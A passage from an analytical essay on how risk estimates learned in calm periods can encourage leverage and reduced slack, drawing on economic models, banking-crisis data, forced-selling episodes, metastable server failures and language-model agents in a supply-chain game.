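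So a modest cost that rises with leverage nearly removes the link between low risk and high leverage. Step 2 of the earlier sequence, where a policy responds to low estimated risk by increasing its exposure, would therefore depend heavily on how lenders price loans. If lenders' own policies learn from the same calm sample, they may charge little extra for high leverage just when borrowers most want it.

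Experts can also remove this cost themselves. If they insure each other against individual disasters, their debts become safe, lenders stop charging extra, and leverage returns to its level in the main example. Brunnermeier and Sannikov see securitization and credit default swaps this way. These products do protect each firm from its own bad luck, but that protection encourages all of them to borrow more, which leaves them more exposed to shocks that no firm can insure against. A learned policy that became very good at hedging one firm's risks could have the same effect, even if its forecasts were right.

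The model's instability also depends on some shocks that experts can't share with households. Brunnermeier and Sannikov acknowledge that it would disappear if experts could hedge all the economy-wide risk. Whether real firms could do this depends partly on which contracts exist and partly on whether anyone could write one for a risk that nobody has identified.

### What ignorance would add

When the experts borrow, they take into account how prices will behave in every state of the economy, including a crisis. But like the investors in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, each expert ignores their own small effect on everyone else, so accurate data can't remove the volatility paradox.

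A policy trained on a calm sample would lack knowledge that restrains the experts. When exogenous risk is only 0.01%, the experts still keep enough of their own money to hold leverage at 10.8, because they fear the price falls that their own selling would cause. With no shocks and no extra cost of borrowing, they would have no such fear, and nothing in the model would limit their leverage. A policy that took a very calm sample as proof of safety would be closer to this second case. Brunnermeier and Sannikov don't include such a policy, so the comparison suggests only that its leverage would be higher, not by how much. In practice, lenders would probably refuse to lend long before leverage became infinite.

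The experts also become more careful when others take more risk. If everyone else is deep in debt, a crisis will bring fire sales, and anyone with cash can buy good assets cheaply, so it is worth holding some cash in reserve. A policy trained without fire sales does not learn to do this. This restraint weakens as such policies control more of the market.

Data from calm periods also understate the worst volatility more when exogenous risk is lower. Near the normal state, measured volatility roughly equals exogenous risk. The worst volatility is 1.7 times the measured figure when exogenous risk is 10%, and 64 times when it is 0.1%. A policy that sizes its positions by variance would be off by the square of that ratio.

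The same problem affects diversification. Brunnermeier and Sannikov show that assets become more closely correlated in a crisis because the same troubled experts hold them all. Suppose each asset has 10% volatility of its own, on top of the economy-wide shocks, and exogenous risk is 1%. Their formula then gives a correlation between two assets of 0.01 in the normal state and 0.36 when endogenous risk is at its highest. A policy that learned the first number would borrow as if spreading a large portfolio across many assets made it safe.

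A policy's lack of experience with crises might make the market calmer for a while. Prices in the model fall a long way partly because buyers fear that they will keep falling. A policy trained on quick recoveries would not have learned to expect this, so it might buy after a small drop and stop the decline early. But it could only do so while it had money or could borrow more, and a policy that had already borrowed heavily might have no money left and be unable to borrow more.

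Brunnermeier and Sannikov mention a simpler two-period model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in which people do ignore some bad events. Financial innovation goes together with higher leverage in that model too. So leverage can rise in calm times even if nobody ignores bad events, but ignoring them would probably make it rise further.

### Volatility before banking crises

Some real investors borrow more in calm markets. *The Volatility Paradox* (2017), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reports that volatility had fallen below its historical average for most types of asset worldwide, and that some institutional investors had responded by increasing their leverage. The paper describes only one moment and does not settle whether the calm was a threat.

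Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm periods tend to come before banking crises. They matched inflation-adjusted monthly stock market returns for 60 countries with 259 banking crises listed by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The data end in 2010 and go back to 1800 for the United States and the United Kingdom, but they cover only 62 years for the average country.

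For each country and year, they calculated volatility from 12 monthly returns. What counts as calm varies widely between countries and centuries, so they also estimated the usual level as a slow-moving trend. They used only past data for the trend, since people at the time couldn't have known what came next. They then measured how far each year's volatility was above or below the trend, and tested whether the average amount above or the average amount below over the previous five years predicted the start of a crisis. Their model controlled for income, inflation, public debt, political institutions, recent crises, and differences between regions and decades.

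Once these other factors were included, volatility below its trend predicted crises, but the overall level of volatility did not. If volatility stayed one percentage point below trend for five years, the chance of a crisis starting in the next year rose by about one percentage point. The average chance is about 3% a year, so this is an increase of roughly a third. If the effect grew in proportion, a gap of three points would double the chance.

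The effect also depended on how long the calm lasted. Danielsson and colleagues estimated it at 0.64 points for one year of low volatility, 1.01 points for five years and 0.84 for ten, and it was no longer statistically significant at eleven. They suggest that people need several years to change their expectations, and that after a very long calm, low volatility starts to seem normal. This timing is more consistent with gradual learning than with a sudden change of mood.

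Danielsson and colleagues then looked at two ways calm could lead to a crisis. Using data for 37 countries since the 1960s, they found that five years of low volatility were followed by unusually high lending relative to GDP. In a smaller set of countries, with data from the 1980s onward, banks and other financial firms also had unusually high leverage after calm periods. Leverage was still unusually high after they controlled for the amount of lending in the economy, so the firms had not simply made more loans with the same capital.

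The leverage result is the closest match to the volatility paradox, but it has the least data. The leverage test uses only 118 observations, compared with 875 for the lending test. When Danielsson and colleagues added dividend yields to the leverage test, the sample fell to 96, and the effect of low volatility was significant only at the 10% level.

### How strong the historical evidence is

The study covers many country-years, but crises are rare and often hit many countries at once. There are 259 in total, or just over four per country. To account for the clustering, Danielsson and colleagues grouped the crises into 48 episodes, such as the Great Depression or the Asian crisis of 1996 to 1998, and counted each episode once. Volatility in the five years before an episode averaged 0.53 points below trend, with a reported *p*-value of 0.048.

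This check is weaker than it looks. Volatility was below trend before 27 of the 48 episodes and above trend before 21, close to an even split. The reported *p*-value matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.095. The average also depends heavily on six episodes: three in Argentina and one each in Peru, Indonesia and Mexico. Without them, average volatility before a crisis was slightly above trend. Some of these countries had been through extreme inflation, so volatility below trend there may have meant only that markets were less chaotic than before.

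The main result holds when Danielsson and colleagues leave out the world wars and the largest international crises, use a different method to estimate the trend, or combine several lists of crises. It also holds in the data from 1985 to 2006. It does not hold before 1914, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found no effect in 24 richer countries between 1967 and 2006, whether they dated the crises by Reinhart and Rogoff's list or by Christina and David Romer's. Since both lists gave the same result, the sample may have had too few crises to show an effect.

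The evidence that low volatility comes before crises is stronger than the evidence that high volatility doesn't. Volatility above trend was also followed by more crises, with an estimated effect of 0.66 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. A direct comparison of the two effects didn't show that they differed in size.

Danielsson and colleagues recommend low volatility as a warning sign for governments. They find that it has a 76% chance of ranking a year just before a crisis as riskier than an ordinary year, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A signal this accurate might catch 70% of crises while giving a false alarm in 30% of other years. In 1,000 country-years with 30 crises, that would mean 21 correct warnings and 291 false ones. Such a signal could justify a closer look at the banks, but a policy that stopped lending at every alarm would almost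 always stop when no crisis was coming.

None of this proves that calm causes crises. Easy money, for example, might both steady the stock market and encourage reckless lending. Danielsson and colleagues found that the link remained when they controlled for interest rates and unusually high credit, which makes this explanation less likely without ruling out others. *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018), their summary for the Federal Reserve, describes strong evidence that low volatility causes crises, but the study itself shows only that low volatility tends to come before them. Annual data also make it hard to see the order of events within a boom, since lending, leverage and share prices can all rise in the same year.

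The historical study doesn't directly test Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model either. It compares calm and turbulent periods within the same country, while their table compares economies where exogenous risk is always high or always low. When exogenous risk is constant, the model predicts the opposite of the historical pattern. Measured volatility in the model is lowest when experts have their full cushion, and it rises as they get closer to a crisis. To produce the historical pattern, exogenous risk would have to fall for some years and then rise while experts still had a cushion suited to the calmer period, or people would have to become overconfident, as in the learning models of the previous section.

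In *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2022) examine the learning explanation more closely by studying economic growth in 73 countries since 1900. They assume that people can't observe risk directly, so each calm year makes people a little surer that risk is low, though by less than the year before. They use the length of the calm as a proxy for the strength of this belief.

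When a calm period lasted longer, growth rose at first, but part of the gain reversed in the second year. Over the whole cycle, a typical increase in the worldwide measure of calm raised growth by a total of 0.7%. But in countries in the top tenth by credit growth, the later slump was three times as large, and the total effect was a loss of 0.65%. Very long calm periods also ended in a net loss. So calm usually helped growth, and did harm mainly when it came with a lot of new debt.

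In this later work, the three economists also try harder to show causation. They isolated the part of the change in perceived risk they could trace to outside events such as natural disasters, and separately used unexpected news reflected in option prices. Both approaches gave the same boom and reversal. But they measured the effect on growth, not banking crises, and because the same economists produced the 2018 result, this isn't an independent replication of it.

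*Tackling the volatility paradox*, a study of firms in 50 countries over more than 30 years, provides evidence from outside that group. It measures how long one firm's losses continue to raise risk in the rest of the financial system. This period shortens before crises, during stock market booms and when banks take more risk, and lengthens during crises and fire sales. A policy trained on the years just before a crisis would therefore be trained on many losses, but the effects of most would fade quickly, so it could reasonably learn that the best response to a loss is to wait.

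## How a price fall turns into forced selling

A policy trained on quick recoveries may try to wait out a price fall, but borrowers can't always wait. Lenders, risk departments and funds' own rules set a maximum exposure, and a borrower whose losses push it over that maximum has to sell, even if it expects the price to recover. Many of these limits depend on recent volatility, so they allow the most borrowing after a calm period and tighten as prices fall.

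### Limits that loosen in calm markets

Banks and funds often limit their value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed only rarely over a stated period. If daily returns follow the normal distribution, a loss of at least two standard deviations happens about one day in 44. With daily volatility of 0.5%, a two-standard-deviation loss is 1% of assets. A firm that limits this loss to 4% of equity can hold assets worth four times its equity, which is a leverage of 4. If its volatility estimate doubles to 1%, the same limit allows leverage of only 2.

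Volatility targeting works similarly. A fund that aims for volatility of 10% a year puts twice its equity into an asset with volatility of 5%, but only half its equity if the asset's volatility is 20%. Under both rules, doubling the volatility estimate halves the permitted position. The position rule from portfolio theory, which divides by variance, would cut it to a quarter.

Lenders also require a fund that borrows against its bonds or shares to keep the debt below a set fraction of their value. If the price falls too far, the lender demands that the fund repay part of the loan (a margin call), and can seize the assets if the fund doesn't pay. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) notes that these loans often last only a day, so lenders can change the terms quickly. In 2006, after several good years, leverage on top-rated mortgage securities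 reached 60 to 1, so a price fall of 1.7% would wipe out the money the borrower had put in.

Under a volatility-based limit, a one-day price fall forces a larger proportional cut in the position if the market was calmer beforehand. Suppose a firm estimates volatility from the last 33 trading days, and daily volatility has been 0.5%. A 5% fall in one day doubles the estimate to 1%. If daily volatility had been 1%, the same fall would have raised the estimate by only 31%. If it had been 0.25%, the estimate would have risen to 3.6 times its old level.

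These limits apply to a learned policy as much as to a human trader. The policy has to sell if its owner's risk department or lender enforces a limit, even if it would otherwise have held on through the fall.

### A worked example

A fund has assets of 40, debt of 30 and equity of 10, so its leverage is 4, which is its limit. A 5% price fall reduces its assets to 38 and its equity to 8, which raises its leverage to 4.75. If the limit stays at 4, equity of 8 supports assets of 32, so the fund sells 6 and uses the money to repay debt. If the volatility estimate doubles and the limit halves to 2, equity of 8 supports only 16, and the fund has to sell 22.

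Cash from outside could prevent the sale. If the fund's owners put in another 1.5 and used it to repay debt, leverage would return to 4. To meet the lower limit of 2, they would have to put in 11, which is more than the fund's original equity. A modest reserve is therefore enough if the limit stays at 4, but not if it drops to 2.

Now suppose each unit the fund sells lowers the price by another 0.2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the fund sells at the price before this further drop.

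| | Limit stays at 4 | Limit falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in first round | 6 | 22 |
| Further price fall | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Equity afterward | 7.62 | 7.30 |
| Leverage afterward | 4.15 | 2.10 |
| Sale in second round | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Total price fall after both rounds | 6.4% | 9.3% |

With the lower limit, the fund ends up with less leverage and needs to sell little in the second round. But the price falls further, so everyone else who holds the asset loses more. Another fund with leverage of 4 that hadn't sold would lose 37% of its equity instead of 25%. The second round could also be larger than the table shows, because the extra 4.4% fall would raise the 33-day volatility estimate to 2.5 times its original level and lower the limit to 1.6. The fund would then have to sell 3.7 instead of 0.70.

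With a fixed limit *L*, a fund with equity *E* has to sell *L*(*L* − 1)*rE* after a price fall of *r*. In the example, that is 4 × 3 × 0.05 × 10, or 6. If each unit sold lowers the price by a fraction *k*, and *A* is the fund's assets, each fall in price is about φ times as large as the one before, where

φ = *kA*(*L* − 1)

This formula has the same form as the one in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, with *kA* as the price response. For the fund in the example, φ is 0.24, so the falls shrink quickly. If five such funds hold the same asset, *A* is 200 and φ is 1.2. Each fall is then larger than the last, and the selling continues until the funds have nothing left to sell, lenders relax their terms or other buyers step in.

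If the limit itself drops by η percent for each 1% fall in price, φ becomes roughly *kA*(*L* − 1 + η). In the example, the limit fell by 50% after a 5% price fall, so η was about 10, more than three times *L* − 1. But η is close to zero on ordinary days, because a typical price move barely changes the volatility estimate. A calm training sample would therefore contain almost no data on what may be the largest source of selling in a crisis.

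### Simulated funds with margin calls

Thurner and colleagues tested how much damage this feedback can do in a simulated market with one asset. Some traders buy and sell almost at random, and their trades pull the price only weakly toward the asset's true value. Ten funds buy the asset when its price is below the true value and hold none of it when the price is above. The funds differ only in how aggressively they buy as the asset gets cheaper. They can borrow from a bank up to a maximum leverage, and outside investors move money toward funds with good recent returns.

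Buying cheap assets normally steadies a market. When these funds can't borrow, volatility is slightly lower than with the random traders alone, and returns stay close to the normal distribution. But a fund at its leverage limit has to sell when the price falls, even though the asset has become a better bargain, because the fund's equity shrinks faster than the value of its assets.

With a maximum leverage of 10, most price changes become smaller, but large falls become much more common than under a normal distribution. Among the largest falls, one twice as big is only about six times as rare, whereas under a normal distribution a fall of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than a fall of three. With a maximum leverage of about 7.5, large falls follow a pattern similar to that in US share prices.

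The largest price falls all happen when at least one fund is at its limit. In the crashes that Thurner and colleagues examine closely, the random traders' demand changes by an ordinary amount. The same change would have done little earlier, when the funds had less debt. This is good evidence for the weak claim, that leverage increases the damage from an outside trigger. It doesn't establish the strong claim, because the random traders supply outside shocks throughout.

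Leverage in the simulation rises during good times even though no fund changes its strategy. Aggressive funds borrow more and earn more, so they grow and attract new money, until a crash wipes most of them out. Thurner and colleagues gave nine funds a maximum leverage of 3 and varied the limit for the tenth, which earned higher returns when it could borrow more than the others. A company that gave the most money to the trading policies with the best recent profits would also select for leverage, even if none of the policies had learned to borrow more.

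Thurner and colleagues then had the bank lower its leverage limit when the price had been volatile over the previous ten periods. With a maximum of 10, the adjusted limit would be about 8.9 when volatility was 3.5% per period and 6.7 when it was 7%. When maximum leverage was between 7 and 15, more funds defaulted under the adjusted limit than under the fixed one, even though the adjusted limit was never higher. The adjusted limit made all the funds sell at once, when the price was already falling. The price was also more volatile and, on average, further from the true value.

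The bank in this model never runs out of money and keeps lending after a default, which probably makes the crashes milder. But the feedback depends on forced sales. Thurner and colleagues point out that it would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and lenders kept a failed fund's assets instead of selling them. Something like this happened when two Bear Stearns hedge funds failed, because the lender found so few buyers that it gave up trying to sell.

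### Leverage cycles

Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found signs of this behavior in the accounts of large US investment banks. A borrower that does nothing becomes more leveraged when prices fall, but leverage at these banks rose when their total assets grew and fell when their assets shrank. The banks were borrowing to buy more in good times and selling to repay debt in bad ones. Adrian and Shin call this procyclical leverage and trace it to VaR limits.

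*Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (Adrian and Boyarchenko, 2012) puts such limits into a model of the whole economy. Financial firms in this model have to reduce their leverage when volatility rises, whereas experts' leverage in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model rises as they lose money. The paper compares this economy with one in which the limit never changes. With the fixed limit, the price of capital is constant and output varies only with productivity. With the volatility-based limit, the economy grows faster and household spending is steadier in normal times, but there are occasional crises. A regulator who replaced it with a fixed limit would therefore lose some of these benefits. Tightening the volatility-based limit makes crises less likely but credit more expensive.

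The instability of such a market depends partly on how rich the leveraged traders are. In Thurner and colleagues' simulation, poor funds trade too little to matter, while very rich ones buy so much as soon as the asset is slightly underpriced that the price can't fall far. Crashes happen at intermediate levels of wealth, when the funds' demand is comparable to the random traders'. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's model, in which traders face VaR limits, also produces the most amplification at intermediate levels of capital.

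*The Dynamics of the Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2015) comes closer to supporting the strong claim that policies trained in calm periods can cause crises. In its model, banks estimate risk from past prices and borrow up to a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. Their buying raises prices steadily, which lowers the risk estimate, so the limit allows more debt. Eventually a small fall in prices raises the risk estimate enough to force sales, and the market collapses. Leverage is then low, calm returns and the process starts again. The banks' own behavior produces this cycle without a large outside shock.

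Aymanns and Farmer find that the market always becomes unstable above some level of leverage. That level is higher if the rule allows more leverage in volatile markets and less in calm ones, the reverse of a VaR limit. In a later paper with Fabio Caccioli and Vincent Tan, they roughly matched a similar model to real data and got a slow boom and a crash every 10 to 15 years. The result could also hold for a learned policy that reacts to volatility in the same way, since the banks' strategy is simple, but they didn't train one in either paper.

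### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a rule that pension funds used to cap their losses by selling shares, or futures on a share index, as the market fell. By the autumn of 1987 it covered an estimated $60 to $90 billion of US shares. Its designers derived the rule from option pricing theory, using an estimate of volatility, rather than by training a model. They assumed that users could sell at close to the current price, which is reasonable for one fund but not if all of them sell at once.

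US share prices rose by over a third in the first eight months of the year, so the period before the crash was more a boom than a calm. In mid-October, disappointing trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started a decline of about 10% in three days. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold about $12 billion in those three days, but they had sold only about $4 billion, according to the presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady. Other traders knew that more selling was coming, so they had a reason to sell first. On Monday 19 October, the insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%.

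The insurers accounted for only about 15% of that day's sales in the share and index futures markets. Share prices also fell steeply in countries with little portfolio insurance, so the rule probably made the US crash worse but can't explain all of it. The episode shows that forced selling doesn't require debt. Thurner and colleagues make the same point about stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level.

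### Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

Quantitative equity funds buy shares that their statistical models rate highly and bet against shares that the models rate poorly. The two sets of positions are about equal in size, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on the funds. In the years before 2007, markets were mostly calm and the returns on these strategies shrank, so some funds borrowed more to keep up their profits.

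Between 7 and 9 August 2007, many of these funds suffered large losses at once. According to the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, whose explanation Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) summarize in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, one or more large quantitative portfolios had to reduce their debt quickly. Their sales lowered the prices of the shares that similar funds owned, and their purchases raised the prices of the shares those funds had bet against. The funds had no formal connection to one another, so the losses spread only through prices.

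Khandani and Lo suspected that the original seller needed cash after losses in the mortgage market, but they could not identify the seller. They also simulated a simple strategy of this kind without borrowing. It lost about 6.9% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. A fund with high leverage would have lost several times as much, and one that sold on the third day would have missed the recovery.

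This is the older case closest to a learned policy, because people used historical data to choose which features of a share predicted its return. But humans made the decision to borrow, and risk limits and lenders' demands probably caused much of the selling.

### Volatility products in February 2018

Bets on calm markets are a clear example of how calm can lead to forced selling. The VIX index measures how much option prices imply US shares will move over the next month. It averaged about 11 in 2017, its lowest yearly average since the series began in 1990. Investors could profit from the calm by buying exchange-traded products that gained when VIX futures fell. One of the largest, known by its ticker XIV, nearly tripled in price that year and held almost $2 billion by early 2018.

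These products followed a fixed rule, not one learned from data. At the end of each day, each product adjusted its position so that a 1% rise in VIX futures the next day would cost it 1% of its value. The formula from the worked example gives the size of this adjustment. Here *L* is −1, so *L*(*L* − 1) is 2, and if futures rose by 30%, the product had to buy futures worth 60% of its starting value. This buying pushed futures up further and increased the product's losses.

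On Friday 2 February, a report of rising US wages made investors worry about inflation, and shares began to fall. The following Monday, the S&P 500 index of US shares lost 4.1%, and the VIX jumped from 17 to 37. Near the close, the products all had to buy futures at once, and other traders knew it. XIV lost about 96% of its value and closed permanently soon afterward.

Here the calm made the bet profitable, and the profits attracted enough money for the automatic buying to move the market. But the trigger came from outside, and the damage to the wider market was limited. US shares fell by about 10% from their January peak, and there was no banking crisis.

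### Silver in January 2026

The same formula applies to a fund that promises twice the daily return of an asset. With *L* equal to 2, *L*(*L* − 1) is again 2, so after a 30% fall the fund has to sell an amount equal to 60% of its starting equity. *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), a review by the Bank for International Settlements, describes how funds of this kind contributed to a crash in silver in late January 2026, when the price fell by about 30% in a single day, its largest daily loss since the 1980s.

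Like the crash of 1987, this one followed a boom. Silver doubled in 2025 and rose by more than 50% in January 2026, mostly because small investors were buying. The crash coincided with changing expectations about the dollar and interest rates, but the BIS found it hard to explain the crash with economic news. As the price fell, the leveraged funds sold to keep their daily leverage constant. Exchanges also raised the collateral they required, so investors who had borrowed to buy silver futures had to sell as well.

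The BIS measures how much of the futures market the leveraged funds would have to sell for a given fall in price. This figure doubled during 2025. If it reached 0.1, a 30% fall would force them to sell 3% of the market. The funds' formula hadn't changed in that time, so anyone who tested it on older prices would have underestimated its effect.

### The Situational Awareness fund in July 2026

Situational Awareness is a hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded to invest in companies that benefit from AI. People chose its trades, and Aldridge and Krawciw use it as an example of a fund without an algorithm in control. Drawing on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, Roytburg (2026) writes in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had grown to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own, which gives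 it a leverage (assets divided by equity) of 4 to 5.

The fund had reportedly returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Other investors were borrowing heavily too. In opening remarks that July, the Bank of England (2026) pointed to record balances at prime brokers, the parts of banks that lend to hedge funds.

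In late July, shares of memory chip makers fell steeply because of doubts about AI spending. According to Roytburg, banks then demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise the cash, which lowered prices further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) confirms that margin calls led to the sales and that the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public shares. Roytburg reports that Citadel paid over 10% less than the market price. A fund with leverage of 4 that sold everything at a 10% discount would lose 40% of its equity.

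The fund lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year, which fits the reported gain in the first half. The July loss is harder to reconcile with the reported leverage of 4. Some of the chip shares fell by 30%, and a fall that large across the whole portfolio would have wiped the fund out. But the fund also owned part of the AI company Anthropic, which it didn't have to sell to Citadel, and had bets on falling prices that may have gained.

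At least one of the fund's investors also lost money. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the trading firm lost about $15 billion in July, partly through its stake in the fund. Jane Street then took less risk in other strategies, including ones that had not caused the losses. But Citadel had the money to buy when the fund needed to sell, and according to The Decoder, the market recovered soon afterward.

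Later in the year, hedge funds also reduced their debts in European government bonds. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes many hedge funds using borrowed money for similar trades in several countries' bonds. Their selling seems to have contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, but it had limited effects on other bond markets, and trading in British government bonds continued normally.

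## Reduced slack in supply, computing and human skill

A warehouse or computer network with no debt can still become fragile if its managers cut slack, such as spare stock, idle servers or staff who can work without software. A policy rewarded for lowering costs will tend to remove this slack, just as a trading policy rewarded only for returns tends to borrow.

### A queue with little spare capacity

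Suppose a single server handles jobs one at a time, in the order they arrive. Jobs arrive at random around a steady average rate, and each takes a random time to finish. In the standard model of such a queue, the gaps between arrivals and the service times both follow exponential distributions. If the server is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average job spends *T* service times in the system, including its own service, where

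*T* = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Raising use from 80% to 95% increases *T* from 5 to 20, but it lets a manager handle 19% more jobs with the same server. If customers don't mind the longer wait, that is a real saving.

If demand rises by 4%, the server that was 80% busy becomes 83.2% busy and its average time rises to about 6, while the server that was 95% busy becomes 98.8% busy and its average time rises to about 83. A 6% rise would take the busier server past 100%, and its queue would grow for as long as the rise lasted.

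These are long-run averages. At 98.8% use, a queue takes tens of thousands of service times to settle at its average, so a short rise in demand does much less harm than the average suggests. A policy trained only on short rises would underestimate the harm from a long one.

The formula for *T* is also the formula for leverage. If we treat capacity as assets of 100 and the workload as debt of 80, the idle capacity is equity of 20, and leverage is 5. Losing 1% of capacity then removes 5% of the idle capacity. With a workload of 95, the same loss removes 20% of the idle capacity.

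Unlike a fund that has to sell into a falling market, a busy queue doesn't make its own problem worse. It drains when demand returns to normal, so the example supports only the weak claim that less slack lets an outside shock do more damage. An overload can outlast the shock only if the delays create more work.

### Overloads that outlast their trigger

In computer networks, delays create more work because a program that gets no answer within a set time, called the timeout, usually sends its request again. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger is gone. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because engineers in control systems, health care and operations research already knew the pattern.

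*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A brief fault slows it down, requests time out, and the clients send each one again, so the load doubles to 560. When the fault ends, the load is still above the server's capacity, so most requests time out and the retries continue. The server also wastes some of its work answering retries of requests it has already served, as *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) points out.

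Data from a server with plenty of slack would contain almost no warning of this. If clients in the queue described earlier give up after 100 service times, about two jobs in a billion would time out at 80% use, compared with about one in 150 at 95%.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, calculate how much slack guarantees recovery. A load is safe if it is below the server's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work. If clients retry at most once, the factor is 2, and a server that can handle 300 requests is safe below 150. With two retries the limit is 100, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. Capping retries therefore raises the limit, but a server loaded above it remains vulnerable. In the example in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, the failure stops entirely if clients wait longer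 after each failed attempt, or if the server puts original requests ahead of retries.

Few operators want to leave half their capacity idle. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000. While the cache works, this appears to be a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the cache fails, the database receives up to ten times the load it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the load stays high.

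Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including one at Twitter that they examined from inside the company. Retries kept more than half of the 22 failures going, and the longest lasted over three days. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Identifying these failures took some judgment, because many of the reports gave little detail. The sample also leans toward severe cases, since companies rarely publish reports on small ones. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

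One case shows the value of slack. A database cluster running at only 10% to 30% of its capacity was hit by a large trigger and heavy retries, but it recovered by itself once the trigger had passed. At Twitter, a load test on a busy day caused a core service to fail. Memory clean-up slowed the service, which lengthened the queue and created more memory to clean up. Engineers had to cut the load several times and restart the service.

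These failures go further than the weak claim requires, because the damage continues after the shock ends. They don't meet the strong claim, because something other than the lack of slack usually started them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty updates, and about 35% were surges in demand. A server with a steady load of 280 requests and a capacity of 300 would run indefinitely if nothing disturbed it. Huang and colleagues also say that human operators chose to run so close to the limit, so the cases aren't evidence of what a learned policy would choose.

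### Orders that grow along a supply chain

In a supply chain, a firm that reacts to a change in demand passes a larger change on to its supplier. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Suppose customers buy 4 cases of beer a week from a retailer, which keeps three weeks of sales in stock or on order. When sales rise to 8, the retailer orders 20 cases, 8 to replace what it sold and 12 to raise its stock target from 12 to 24. If the wholesaler follows the same rule and takes 20 as the new level of demand, it orders 68. The distributor then orders 260 and the factory starts making 1,028, but the next week the retailer orders only 8 to replace what it sold.

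Real managers smooth their forecasts, so they react less than this. But slower deliveries make the effect worse, because each firm has to cover more weeks of sales. Spare stock reduces the effect, since a retailer that can fill a few weeks of extra orders has time to see whether the rise will last.

Business schools teach the effect with the Beer Game, in which four players run a chain like this one. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk, and shipments take about two weeks. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave all four roles to language models. Customers bought 4 units a week for the first four weeks of each 25-week game and 8 a week after that. The study ran every setup 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students.

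| Language model in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Even without training, GPT-5 mini's costs in the game were 33% lower than the student teams' on average, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. But when a model repeated the same game, it sometimes did far worse than its average. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

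Long and colleagues then held customer demand at exactly 4 units every week. Orders still varied from run to run. The variation was small at the retailer and grew further up the chain and later in the game. Small random differences in the models' early decisions changed the stock and backlogs, which changed the next decisions. Taking a majority vote over 10 or 100 answers for each order didn't help, because the models shared a poor strategy. They overreacted to backlogs and tended to leave out goods already on the way.

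This experiment meets part of the test for the strong claim, since the disturbance appeared with no outside shock. But the models hadn't learned to order from a calm sample, and they hadn't reduced any slack. The experiment is evidence that ordering agents can start a disturbance themselves, but not that training in calm conditions leads them to do so.

The joint training even counts somewhat against that idea. Long and colleagues trained one shared model on simulated games in which demand varied around a fixed average. The average ranged from 5 to 20 across games but never jumped during a game. The model still coped with the jump from 4 to 8. Training at different levels of demand seems to have made up for the lack of sudden changes.

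When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of a system-wide goal. However, the joint training behind the results in the table also scored each role on its own costs, so sharing one model may explain more of the difference. A simple spending cap on the untrained Qwen model reduced its average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%.

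### Learned ordering policies and spare stock

Less varied training can make an ordering policy perform much worse. In *gym-invmgmt*, Barati and Hu (2026) tested policies in 22 simulated scenarios, some with steady demand and others with trends, seasonal patterns or sudden shocks. They compared the policies' profits with those of a planner given all future demand in advance. A policy trained to imitate an expert earned about 95% of the planner's profit under steady demand but only 33% when demand shifted.

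Barati and Hu also trained policies on randomly varied conditions. The best of these earned about 75% across all scenarios. However, it had a different design from the imitator and more information about demand, so the variety in its training may not explain all of the improvement.

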